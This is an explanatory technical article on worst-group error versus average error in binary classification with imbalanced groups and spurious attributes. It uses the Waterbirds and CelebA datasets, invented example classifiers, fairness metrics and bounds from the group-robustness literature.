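# Worst-group error and average error in binary classification with imbalanced groups and spurious attributes

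## Labels, attributes and groups in binary classification

Binary classification assigns each input to one of two classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average error, the share of all examples that it gets wrong. Average error can be low even when the classifier is wrong on most members of a small group. Worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group, is designed to expose such failures. The two measures can differ sharply when the groups are very unequal in size and when some property of the input, such as the background of a photograph, usually occurs with one of the classes.

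A classifier learns from training data, a collection of inputs x with their correct labels y, written here as +1 and −1. Developers then measure its error on separate test data. The 0-1 error counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A small change in the classifier's parameters usually leaves this count unchanged, so it gives a training algorithm no direction for adjusting them. Training therefore minimizes a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where f(x) is the classifier's score and the sign of the score is the predicted label. A score of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 if the label is +1 and about 2.13 if it is −1. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Each example has the same weight in that average, so a group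 with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

Every example also has an attribute a, a second binary property that the classifier is not meant to predict. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) divides the input into core features, which depend on the label, and spurious features, which depend on the attribute. In a photograph of a bird, the pixels of the bird are core features and the pixels of the background are spurious features. Each of the four combinations of label and attribute, (y, a), is a group.

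### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout the research. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in a species-recognition dataset and pasted them onto backgrounds from another dataset, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

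For the second dataset they took CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity faces, and used hair color (blond or not) as the label and gender as the attribute. It has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts for all four groups in each part of both datasets:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
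| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Validation data are examples that developers set aside to choose between versions of a classifier. Waterbirds splits the validation and test images of each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land for a reliable error rate. The researchers could balance the backgrounds only because they made the images themselves. CelebA keeps its official split, and its groups are about as imbalanced in the test set as in the training set.

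### Four kinds of unevenness

Class imbalance, attribute imbalance, group imbalance and correlation are easy to run together, since real datasets usually have several of them at once. Small invented datasets of 1,000 examples keep them apart. Here is class imbalance alone:

| | a = +1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | 50 | 50 |
| y = −1 | 450 | 450 |

One class has nine times as many examples as the other, but each class divides evenly between the attribute values, so knowing the attribute is no help in guessing the label. In the next table the classes are equal and one attribute value is rare:

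| | a = +1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | 450 | 50 |
| y = −1 | 450 | 50 |

Again there is no correlation, because a = +1 makes up 90% of both classes. When both imbalances occur together, still without correlation, the smallest group shrinks to 1% of the data:

| | a = +1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | 90 | 10 |
| y = −1 | 810 | 90 |

So severe group imbalance does not require any link between attribute and label. The link can also produce group imbalance by itself, with classes and attribute values both split 500 to 500:

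| | a = +1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | 450 | 50 |
| y = −1 | 50 | 450 |

Balancing the classes cannot balance the groups whenever the attribute is correlated with the label. Suppose the two classes are equal in size, and the share of examples with a = +1 is p in one class and q in the other. The four groups then make up p/2, (1 − p)/2, q/2 and (1 − q)/2 of the data. These shares are equal only if p and q are both one half, but correlation means that p and q differ. For example, if a developer discarded non-blond faces from CelebA at random until the two hair colors were equally common, blond men would still be only 2.9% of the training images.

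The odds ratio measures the strength of the correlation between label and attribute. It is the product of the two counts on one diagonal of the table divided by the product of the other two. It is 1 in the first three tables and 81 in the last. For the training images, it is about 359 in Waterbirds and about 15 in CelebA, so the attribute is a much stronger cue to the label in Waterbirds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, explain the effect of each condition by writing the probability of a label as a product:

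P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

Class imbalance changes the last factor, which is 0.1 for the rare class in the first table, while correlation between the attribute and the label changes the middle factor. In the last table, if an image's core features are too blurred to use and a = +1, the middle factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for y = +1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for y = −1. The attribute alone therefore changes even odds to nine to one in favor of y = +1.

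Attribute imbalance fits the formula less well. Yang and colleagues assign it to the middle factor too, but in the second table that factor is exactly 1 for both attribute values if the core features carry no information about the attribute. In that case, the harm must have another cause. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) offers a plausible explanation: a rare subpopulation has little effect on the training loss, so a model may never learn to classify it, even without a spurious correlation.

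Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation, and CelebA as having class imbalance and spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds training set, only 23% of the birds are waterbirds (the class) and only 26% of the backgrounds are water (the attribute). In CelebA, only 15% of the faces are blond (the class), but the attribute is fairly balanced, with men making up 42% of the faces.

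### Merging four groups into two

Theoretical work often replaces the four groups with two. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, define b = y·a, which is +1 where attribute and label agree and −1 where they conflict. Examples where they agree are normally the majority, and their share of the training set is the majority fraction. In Waterbirds, with waterbirds and water both coded +1, the majority fraction is 95% (4,555 images agree and 240 conflict).

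In this model, merging the groups by whether y and a agree hides no difference in error for a linear classifier without a constant term. The inputs of each group form a bell-shaped cloud whose center has a core part with the sign of y and a spurious part with the sign of a. Reversing both signs reflects the cloud through the origin. The classifier gives a reflected input the opposite score, so its error on (+1, +1) equals its error on (−1, −1). Its errors on the two conflicting groups are equal for the same reason.

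Real data can lack this symmetry, as CelebA does. If blond and female are both coded as +1, the conflicting examples are 1,387 blond men and 71,629 non-blond women, who are the largest of the four groups. The majority fraction is only 55%. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and every non-blond woman right would have an error of 1.9% on the conflicting examples overall and 100% on the blond men.

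The word "majority" is ambiguous for CelebA. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses it for the group in each class that has the attribute correlated with that class. In the non-blond class that group is men, since 98% of men are non-blond, against 76% of women, yet non-blond women outnumber non-blond men. It is safer to keep CelebA's four groups separate and refer to each by name.

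### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when the two variables have no causal link and are correlated by chance or because a third variable affects both. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts its formal definition from this idea. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly starts with a feature that often accompanies a class but neither causes it nor results from it.

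The causal reading has the awkward consequence that a spurious correlation can be stable and useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. The causal reading also does not settle whether the correlation between gender and hair color is spurious. If women in the photographs dye their hair blond more often than men do, gender is one of the causes of hair color and the correlation is not spurious. Photographs of wild birds raise the same difficulty, since a duck's species is part of the reason it is on a lake.

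A correlation can also be called spurious if it cannot be expected to hold in other populations or in the future. Yang and colleagues adopt a strict version, in which attribute and label are correlated in the training data but not in the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition by construction, but CelebA does not, because the correlation is nearly the same in its training and test images. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people and 48% of the non-blond people in the training images, and 6.8% and 44% in the test images. Yang and colleagues still count CelebA as an example, which makes sense only if "test data" means a hypothetical population with different group shares. This fits their formal objective, which covers every possible mixture of the groups. Researchers then have to specify which populations matter, because every correlation would be spurious if every conceivable population counted,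 but Bell and Wang find that they rarely do.

Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and concluded that spuriousness usually reflects what developers or users intend and is rarely a property of the data. Waterbirds, for instance, rests on an assumption that the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird. Only 12 of the papers treated spuriousness as a causal matter. More were concerned with failure to generalize (126 papers), irrelevance to the task (104), harm (80) or unlikeness to human judgment (53), with some papers counted more than once.

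This reading is the least objective, but it is the only one that handles hair color and gender without extra assumptions. A user who wants hair color judged from the hair will regard gender as a spurious cue, however reliable it is in the test images. Someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes on celebrity photographs might reasonably accept gender as a cue. The counts in the table cannot show which of them is right. The group error rates are the same in either case, because choosing an attribute fixes the groups.

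### Two senses of "hidden"

The attribute is often described as hidden, though the meaning of the word varies. Behnia and colleagues use it to mean that the classifier must decide from x alone at test time, without receiving a as a separate input. Their training data do record a for every example, so training can treat the groups differently. The classifier may still be able to detect a hidden attribute from x. In a photo of a duck in front of a lake, for example, the lake is visible in the pixels.

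In the stronger sense, nobody has recorded the attribute even for the training data. Ye and colleagues call the spurious attribute "typically unknown", and methods such as *Just Train Twice* (2021) are designed to lower worst-group error without group information in training. Intermediate arrangements are common. The method in *Mind the GAP* trains a model in the ordinary way and then adjusts it on validation images with group labels, which requires far less annotation than labeling the whole training set. Some annotation is hard to avoid, because sorting the mistakes into the four groups requires the attribute in the evaluation data.

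## How worst-group error is defined and how it differs from other measures

Once every test example has a label and an attribute, a classifier's mistakes reduce to four error rates. For a classifier h and a group g = (y, a), the group error is the probability that h gives the wrong label to an example from that group:

e_g = P(h(x) ≠ y | group g)

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, define average error and worst-group error from these rates:

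average error = Σ_g w_g·e_g

worst-group error = max_g e_g

The weight w_g is the group's share of the data, and the four weights add up to 1. A small group has little effect on the weighted sum but can determine the maximum, which is unweighted. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images. If a classifier misclassified all of them and made no other errors, its average error in a population with the same group proportions would be 1.2%, and its worst-group error would be 100%. Many papers report worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-group error.

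### Populations, samples and losses

The formulas describe a population, all the examples the classifier might be given, but developers have only a sample. They estimate each group's error as the share of its test examples that the classifier gets wrong, then take the highest of the four estimates. CelebA has 180 blond men in its test set, so each mistake on them adds more than half a percentage point to that group's estimated error. The estimates require test examples because the classifier has already been fitted to the training examples. In their 2019 paper on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM to 100.0% training accuracy in every group, but it misclassified 40% of the test examples in its worst group.

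Error also differs from the surrogate loss that training minimizes, so the group with the highest error may not be the group with the highest loss. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of group G wrong, with a score of 5 for the wrong label, and gets the rest right with a score of 5 for the correct label. The average logistic loss in G is about 0.51. In group H, it gets 30% wrong with a score of 0.1 for the wrong label, and gets the rest right with a score of 2 for the correct label. The average loss in H is about 0.31, although H has three times the error of G.

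Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to minimize the highest average loss in any group. Lowering that loss also limits the worst-group error. Each misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a group's error is at most its average loss divided by log 2. For example, if the worst-group loss is 0.1, the worst-group error on the same examples is at most about 14.4%.

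### A guarantee for any change in group shares

Suppose the groups' shares change to q_g, while the inputs within each group keep the same distribution. The group errors then stay as they were, and the error in the new population is Σ_g q_g·e_g. No group error exceeds the maximum, and the shares add up to 1, so this sum cannot exceed the maximum either. It equals the maximum when the whole population comes from the worst group. Hence

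max over all q of Σ_g q_g·e_g = max_g e_g

The possible sets of group shares form a simplex, which for four groups is a tetrahedron. At each corner, one group makes up the whole population. The error is linear in the shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner.

A classifier with a worst-group error of 15% will therefore be wrong at most 15% of the time, even if the correlation between attribute and label disappears or reverses, or the class balance changes. This holds only if the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all forest, so worst-group error on that dataset doesn't bound the error on waterbirds photographed on a beach. A change in the mix of landbird species would also break the condition.

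The guarantee can be too cautious, since it covers even a population made up entirely of waterbirds on land. A developer might be confident that every group will always be at least 10% of the population. The highest possible average error is then 0.1 times the sum of the four group errors plus 0.6 times the largest one. For group errors of 1%, 20%, 40% and 5%, that is 30.6% instead of 40%.

The equality also suggests training on the average loss of the right mixture. Sagawa and colleagues prove in the Waterbirds paper that, when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (one with a single valley) and some technical conditions hold, there is a mixture on which the model with the lowest worst-group loss also has the lowest average loss. But finding that mixture is as hard as solving the original problem, and it may not exist for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. In a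 counterexample with two data points, the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

### Origins in fairness audits and robust optimization

Audits for unfairness have a longer history of comparing error rates by group, usually with groups defined by demographic attributes. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier studies of gender and dialect bias in automatic captions and of unequal accuracy in commercial gender classification.

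The mixture argument comes from distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of possible test distributions. Researchers had typically defined this set as every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data. If the set is wide, it includes implausible distributions, and guarding against them can make a model needlessly pessimistic. Work published in 2018 and 2019 instead defined the set as mixtures of groups, which differed in label or data source. Sagawa and colleagues then formed the groups from label and attribute together to target spurious correlations. The measure has remained standard since then. For example, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy as its primary metric and also reports average accuracy.

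### False positives, false negatives and equalized odds

If waterbirds are the positive class, a waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird is a false negative, so the errors on waterbirds are the false negative rates for the two backgrounds, and the errors on landbirds are the two false positive rates. Worst-group error is the highest of these four rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example with two demographic groups, whose true positive rates are 0.7 and 0.4 and whose false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The corresponding errors are 30%, 60%, 20% and 40%, so the worst-group error is 60%.

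*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalized odds, a fairness criterion that also depends on the four group errors. A classifier satisfies it if its true positive rate and false positive rate are each the same for both attribute values. The criterion doesn't limit how high the errors can be, so a classifier that labels photographs by coin flip satisfies it with an error of 50% in every group.

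Equalized odds keeps the error steady when the correlation between the label and the attribute changes. If the error is u on positive examples and v on negative ones, whatever the attribute, then the error on any mixture is P(y = +1)·u + P(y = −1)·v, which does not depend on the attribute. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) calls this steadiness risk invariance and shows that it is nearly equivalent to equalized odds when the label causes the input. Equalized odds implies risk invariance, while algorithms that produce accurate risk-invariant classifiers only come close to satisfying equalized odds. A steady error can still be high, so a developer who wants a low error also has to check its level.

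Each of the four rates is calculated among examples with the same true label, so none of them measures precision, the share of "blond" predictions that are correct. Suppose a classifier had a 10% error in each of CelebA's four groups. Among the men in the test set, it would correctly label 162 of the 180 blond men but also label about 754 non-blond men as blond. Its precision for blond men would be 18%, even though most researchers would consider its worst-group error good. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision across trained models. The counts in CelebA suggest that this happens because a model that finds more members of a rare group usually does so by accepting more false positives from a large one.

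### Seven measures on the same errors

Two invented classifiers for Waterbirds show how far the choice of measure can matter. Classifier A relies partly on the background, while the errors of classifier B depend only on the bird:

| Group | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1% | 10% |
| Landbird on water | 20% | 10% |
| Waterbird on land | 40% | 30% |
| Waterbird on water | 5% | 30% |

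The next table combines these errors, using the training shares as weights where a measure needs them. Class-balanced error is the unweighted mean of the error on landbirds and the error on waterbirds, and worst-class error is the higher of the two. Mean group error weights each of the four groups equally.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 3.1% | 14.6% |
| Class-balanced error | 4.4% | 20% |
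| Worst-class error | 6.8% | 30% |
| Highest error for either background | 7.2% | 27% |
| Mean group error | 16.5% | 20% |
| Largest equalized-odds difference | 35 points | 0 points |
| Worst-group error | 40% | 30% |

A does better than B on five of the seven measures. Worst-class error hides A's weakness on waterbirds on land because 95% of the waterbirds are on water, where A does well. Dividing the images by background alone hides it for a similar reason, since nearly all the images with a land background show landbirds. Mean group error gives waterbirds on land the same weight as any other group, but A's good results on the other groups outweigh its poor results on this one. B does better only on worst-group error and equalized odds, and it would still do better on equalized odds if all its error rates were twice as high.

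### Which average a paper reports

The average error in the table is an estimate for new images with the same group proportions as the training set. The Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Pham and colleagues and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) also use training shares.

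Simply counting mistakes over the test images would give a very different figure for classifier A:

- With training shares: (3,498 × 1% + 184 × 20% + 56 × 40% + 1,057 × 5%) / 4,795 = 3.1%
- With test shares: (2,255 × 1% + 2,255 × 20% + 642 × 40% + 642 × 5%) / 5,794 = 13.2%

For classifier B the averages are 14.6% and 14.4%. They are close because its errors do not depend on the background and the share of waterbirds is almost the same in both sets. Either weighting can be appropriate, depending on whether future data are expected to resemble the training data or to have backgrounds that do not help predict the type of bird, as in the test set. The worst-group error for A is 40% under both weightings, but the gap between it and the average falls from 36.9 points with training shares to 26.8 points with test shares.

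Papers seem to weight groups differently when they calculate average accuracy. In a benchmark comparison, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar worst-group accuracy for ERM, 64.9%, but an average of only 90.7%. Different weights would explain most of the difference in the averages, though the training runs may also have differed. Averages, and gaps calculated from them, are comparable across papers only if the weights are the same.

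### What the maximum leaves out

Two classifiers can have the same worst-group error and differ greatly in the other groups. For example, group errors of 30%, 30%, 30% and 30% have the same maximum as 30%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Reporting the average as well is usually enough to tell such classifiers apart. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) use both measures in training by seeking the lowest average error among models whose error in every group is at most some ceiling γ. If γ is the lowest achievable worst-group error, the average is used only to choose among models that achieve it.

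Breaking ties by the average favors large groups again. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes minimizing the highest group error, then the second highest among the models that remain, and so on. This procedure is unstable. In the paper's example, one classifier has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, and another has errors of slightly more than 50%, 0% and 50%. An exact calculation must choose the first classifier, whose lowest error is 0%. If a small estimation error raises the limit on the maximum slightly, the procedure can choose between the two classifiers by a coin flip for each input. The errors then become roughly 50%, 25% and 25%, which raises the lowest error from 0% to 25%. The paper therefore defines an approximate version of the criterion that tolerates such estimation errors.

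Another complaint is that concern for the worst group can harm everyone else. This is a more serious problem for criteria that require equal errors than for worst-group error. If one group is harder to classify than the others, a developer may be able to equalize the errors only by raising the error on the easier groups. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm, where most of the families are disadvantaged and nobody gains from extra mistakes.

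Minimizing the maximum group error never requires raising any group's error just to make the groups equal. If a classifier has the same error c in every group, its maximum is c, so the classifier with the lowest possible maximum has an error of at most c in every group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add the condition that the classifier be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative lowers one group's error without raising another's. This rules out unnecessary harm to the groups below the maximum. They leave policymakers to decide whether to raise the other groups' errors afterwards for the sake of equality.

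Two classifiers may both be Pareto efficient even when few people would accept switching from one to the other to reduce worst-group error. For example, changing the group errors from 30%, 1%, 1% and 1% to 29%, 28%, 28% and 28% lowers the worst-group error by one percentage point but raises each of the others by 27. Setting a ceiling γ on worst-group error handles this case better, because with γ at 30%, minimizing average error would keep the original classifier.

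### Noisy labels and excess risk

A group whose labels are partly wrong can determine the maximum on its own. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the problem with an estimate of a number under squared loss. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. Risk is the expected loss, and regret (or excess risk) is the risk minus the lowest risk that any available estimate achieves on the same distribution:

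| Estimate | Risk, always 0.1 | Risk, 0 or 1 | Regret, always 0.1 | Regret, 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The highest risk is lower for 0.6 only because of the noisy distribution, on which both estimates do badly. The highest regret is much lower for 0.3. Agarwal and Zhang therefore recommend minimizing the highest regret, but they also describe a case in which doing so leads to a bad choice. A model with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions can have a slightly lower highest regret than one with risks of 0.51 and 0.4. Regret is also harder to calculate because it requires the lowest achievable risk for each distribution. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) runs a separate optimization for each one.

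Regret has no advantage over error when groups are formed from label and attribute, because the two are equal. Every example in such a group has the same recorded label, so a classifier that always predicts that label makes no errors in the group, and the lowest achievable error is zero. The formula in Martinez and colleagues leads to the same result. With cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss, a group's lowest achievable risk is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input and the group are known, and this is zero if the group includes the label.

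Label noise still does damage because reducing the error in one group can increase it in another. Suppose that 30% of the images labeled as waterbirds on land actually showed landbirds on land. A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would have an error of 30% in that group and 0% in the others. It could reduce the 30% only by classifying some landbirds on land as waterbirds, because the mislabeled images look just like other images of landbirds on land. The worst-group error is lowest when the classifier does this for 23% of landbirds on land, which gives both groups an error of 23%. With the groups in their training proportions, the average error would rise from 0.35% to about 17%.

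That outcome is undesirable even though it is Pareto-efficient. A ceiling of 30% would avoid it, but a developer would have to know roughly how noisy the labels were to choose that ceiling. It is therefore worth checking a sample of the worst group's labels before attributing the group's error to the classifier.

### How the choice of groups affects the result

Worst-group error depends on how the researcher divides the data into groups. Splitting a group can raise the worst-group error but never lower it, because the group's error is a weighted average of the errors in its parts, so at least one part has an error at least as high. Classifier A has a worst-group error of 6.8% when the groups are the two classes and 40% when they are the four combinations of class and background. If every example were its own group, any classifier that made a mistake would have a worst-group error of 100%.

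Worst-group error is therefore informative only if the groups are chosen for a reason. For Waterbirds, the reason is a suspicion that models use the background. Checking whether a model uses the bird's color would require different groups, because a low worst-group error across backgrounds would not rule that out. Groups may also overlap, as Diana and colleagues allow in *Minimax Group Fairness*, so a developer can check several attributes without dividing the data into every combination of them.

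Training may be less sensitive to the exact choice of attributes. Sagawa and colleagues repeated a CelebA experiment with 64 groups defined by hair color, lipstick in place of gender, and four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Group DRO was 78.9% accurate on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it was trained with those four groups and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is closely related to gender, so the experiment does not show what happens when a researcher misses the relevant attribute entirely.

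## How far average error and worst-group error can differ

Average error limits worst-group error only loosely when the smallest group is small. If ε is the average error and w_min is the smallest group's share of the population, then

ε ≤ worst-group error ≤ ε / w_min

The lower bound holds because a weighted mean cannot exceed the largest number in it. For the upper bound, let the worst group have share w and error e. It contributes w·e to the average error ε, and the other groups contribute at least zero, so w·e ≤ ε and e ≤ ε/w. Since w is at least the smallest group share, w_min, it follows that e ≤ ε/w_min.

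Worst-group error equals the average error, ε, when every group has the same error. It reaches its upper bound, ε/w_min, when all the mistakes fall in the smallest group, where w_min is that group's share of the data. When ε exceeds w_min, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain worst-group error.

For Waterbirds, the smallest group's share, w_min, is 1.17% (56 of the 4,795 training images). In a population with these group shares, worst-group error can be as high as 43% when average error is 0.5%, and as high as 100% when average error is 1.17%. For CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men, worst-group error can reach 100% when average error is 0.85%, which is that group's share.

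Worst-group error can exceed average error by as much as 1 − w_min, where w_min is the smallest group's share of the data. That limit is 98.8 percentage points for Waterbirds and 75 points for four groups of equal size. Actual gaps are smaller, but Pham and colleagues report that they were still 40 to 60 points in earlier ERM experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds.

The upper bound also applies when the groups are unknown. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) presents a procedure for estimating the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size. If any set of examples can be a subpopulation, the error in a share α of the population can be at most ε/α, capped at 100%, because the worst subpopulation contains as many of the mistakes as will fit.

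### What a small group's errors cost

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.17%, so a 40% error on them adds only 0.4 × 1.17 = 0.47 points to the average error. A one-point drop in average error from improvements on other birds would offset an increase of 4,795/56, or about 85.6, points in this group's error. In a new sample of the same size and proportions, a classifier could correct 48 mistakes on other birds, start misclassifying 48 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and keep the same average error. For blond men in CelebA, the corresponding figure is even higher, at about 117 points.

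Two invented classifiers show how this can reverse a choice between models:

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Error on waterbirds on land | 75% | 10% |
| Error on each of the other groups | 1% | 2% |
| Average error | 1.86% | 2.09% |
| Worst-group error | 75% | 10% |

D's error on waterbirds on land is 65 points lower than C's, which lowers its average error by 0.76 points. But its error on all the other birds is one point higher, which adds 0.99 points to the average. A developer who selects the model with the lowest average error will therefore choose C.

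### Where a gap comes from

Unequal group shares allow a large gap between average and worst-group error, but they do not cause one by themselves. If one rule has the lowest achievable error in every group, it also has the lowest average error for any mixture of the groups, and any other rule with the same average must match its error in every group present. If training finds such a rule exactly, the group errors are the same whether the smallest group makes up 25% of the data or 0.1%.

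This condition is strict when the groups depend on the label. The lowest achievable error in each group is then zero, so a rule that is best for all four groups must make no mistakes. The condition is easier to meet when the groups depend only on the attribute. For example, the same way of reading X-rays might be best at two hospitals but have an error of 5% at one and 15% at the other, where the images are blurrier. The worst-group error is then 15% for any mixture of patients, but the average error changes with the mixture, so the gap is 9 points if the first hospital has 90% of the patients and 5 points if it has half of them.

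A gap can therefore arise in several ways:

- The groups may conflict over the best rule. If a blurred photograph could show either kind of bird, answering "landbird" helps landbirds at the expense of waterbirds, and the lowest average error favors the larger group.
- Training may learn a group's pattern less accurately because it has few examples of that group, or many fewer than of the others.
- A group may be inherently harder, as with the blurrier X-rays, so that its error would be higher even with unlimited data and equal shares.

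If an experiment changes only the groups' shares of the training data, differences in how hard the groups are to classify can't explain a change in their errors. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) ran such an experiment in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, using simulated data and TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tabular data. With two majority groups at 45% of the training data each and two minority groups at 5% each, the model's accuracy was about 66% averaged equally over the groups and about 31% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy fell more sharply than the mean as the majority groups' share grew.

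TabPFN-3 classifies a new row by a weighted vote of the labeled training rows. For majority-group test rows, a median of 97% of the weight went to training rows from the same group, compared with 23% for minority-group rows. Kim and colleagues then retrained the 8,320 parameters that adjust these weights, about 0.016% of the model, with an objective that protects the worst of several estimated groups. The minority median rose to 56%, and worst-group accuracy fell much less as the imbalance increased. Because they added no data, a shortage of minority examples cannot fully explain the original drop in worst-group accuracy.

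### Class imbalance without an attribute

Conflict between groups needs neither an attribute nor a shortage of data. Suppose that the input is a single number x. It follows a Gaussian distribution with mean +1 for the label +1 and mean −1 for the label −1, both with standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts +1 when x is above a threshold t. If a share π of the population has the label +1, the average error is

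π·Φ(t − 1) + (1 − π)·Φ(−t − 1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Moving the threshold slightly to the right loses some +1 examples and gains some −1 examples. The average is lowest where the losses and gains balance, which happens at

t = ½·log((1 − π)/π)

With equal classes the threshold is 0. As the label +1 becomes rarer, the threshold moves toward and then past the center of that class:

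| Share with label +1 | Best threshold | Error on +1 | Error on −1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 28.2% | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 53.9% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90.3% | 0.05% | 0.95% |

The average error falls from row to row while the error on the rare class rises. Adding an attribute unrelated to x within each class would not change these results. At a share of 10%, both groups with the label +1 would have an error of 53.9%, and the gap would be 47 points even with no spurious correlation.

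Better features would reduce the error on the rare class, but more data would not, since these thresholds already minimize average error. If the means were +3 and −3, the best threshold for average error at a 10% share would be 0.37, and the error on the rare class would be only 0.4%. The classes would overlap so little that one threshold could give both a low error.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows that class imbalance can shift the threshold even when the training examples of the two classes do not overlap. Training a linear classifier with the logistic loss on such examples leads to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. In one dimension, its threshold is halfway between the highest −1 example and the lowest +1 example. A larger sample usually contains more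 extreme values, so the common class extends further toward the rare one and moves the threshold in that direction.

For instance, suppose the common class has 10,000 examples around −4 and the rare class has 100 around +4, both with standard deviation 1. On average, the highest value in the common class is 3.85 above its mean and the lowest value in the rare class is 2.51 below its mean, which puts the threshold at about 0.67 instead of 0. The error on the rare class is then about 0.04%, which is still tiny but about 14 times the error at a threshold of 0. The class imbalance causes this shift, not the small number of rare examples, because 100 examples of each class would give a threshold of 0 on average.

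The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class were spread uniformly over a fixed range, even a moderately large sample would nearly reach its ends. Both classes would then extend about equally far, and the threshold would barely move.

### A bound on the gap within a class

Average error alone gives a weak limit on worst-group error, but inspecting the inside of a neural network can give a tighter one. The last layer of a network calculates its scores from a list of numbers called the representation of the input. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, measure the average distance D between the representations of examples that share a label but differ in the attribute, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. They call this distance the alignment loss. For a class with two groups, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

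worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·C₁·D + C₂·√(8·log(2/δ)/n)

Both losses on the left are for that class alone. B bounds the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ bounds how fast the loss changes with the scores, C₂ is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of training examples in the smaller group.

The first term follows from comparing pairs of examples, one from each group. If their representations are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most B·d and their losses by at most B·C₁·d. Averaging over all pairs bounds the difference between the groups' average losses. The second term accounts for the difference between the training sample and the population.

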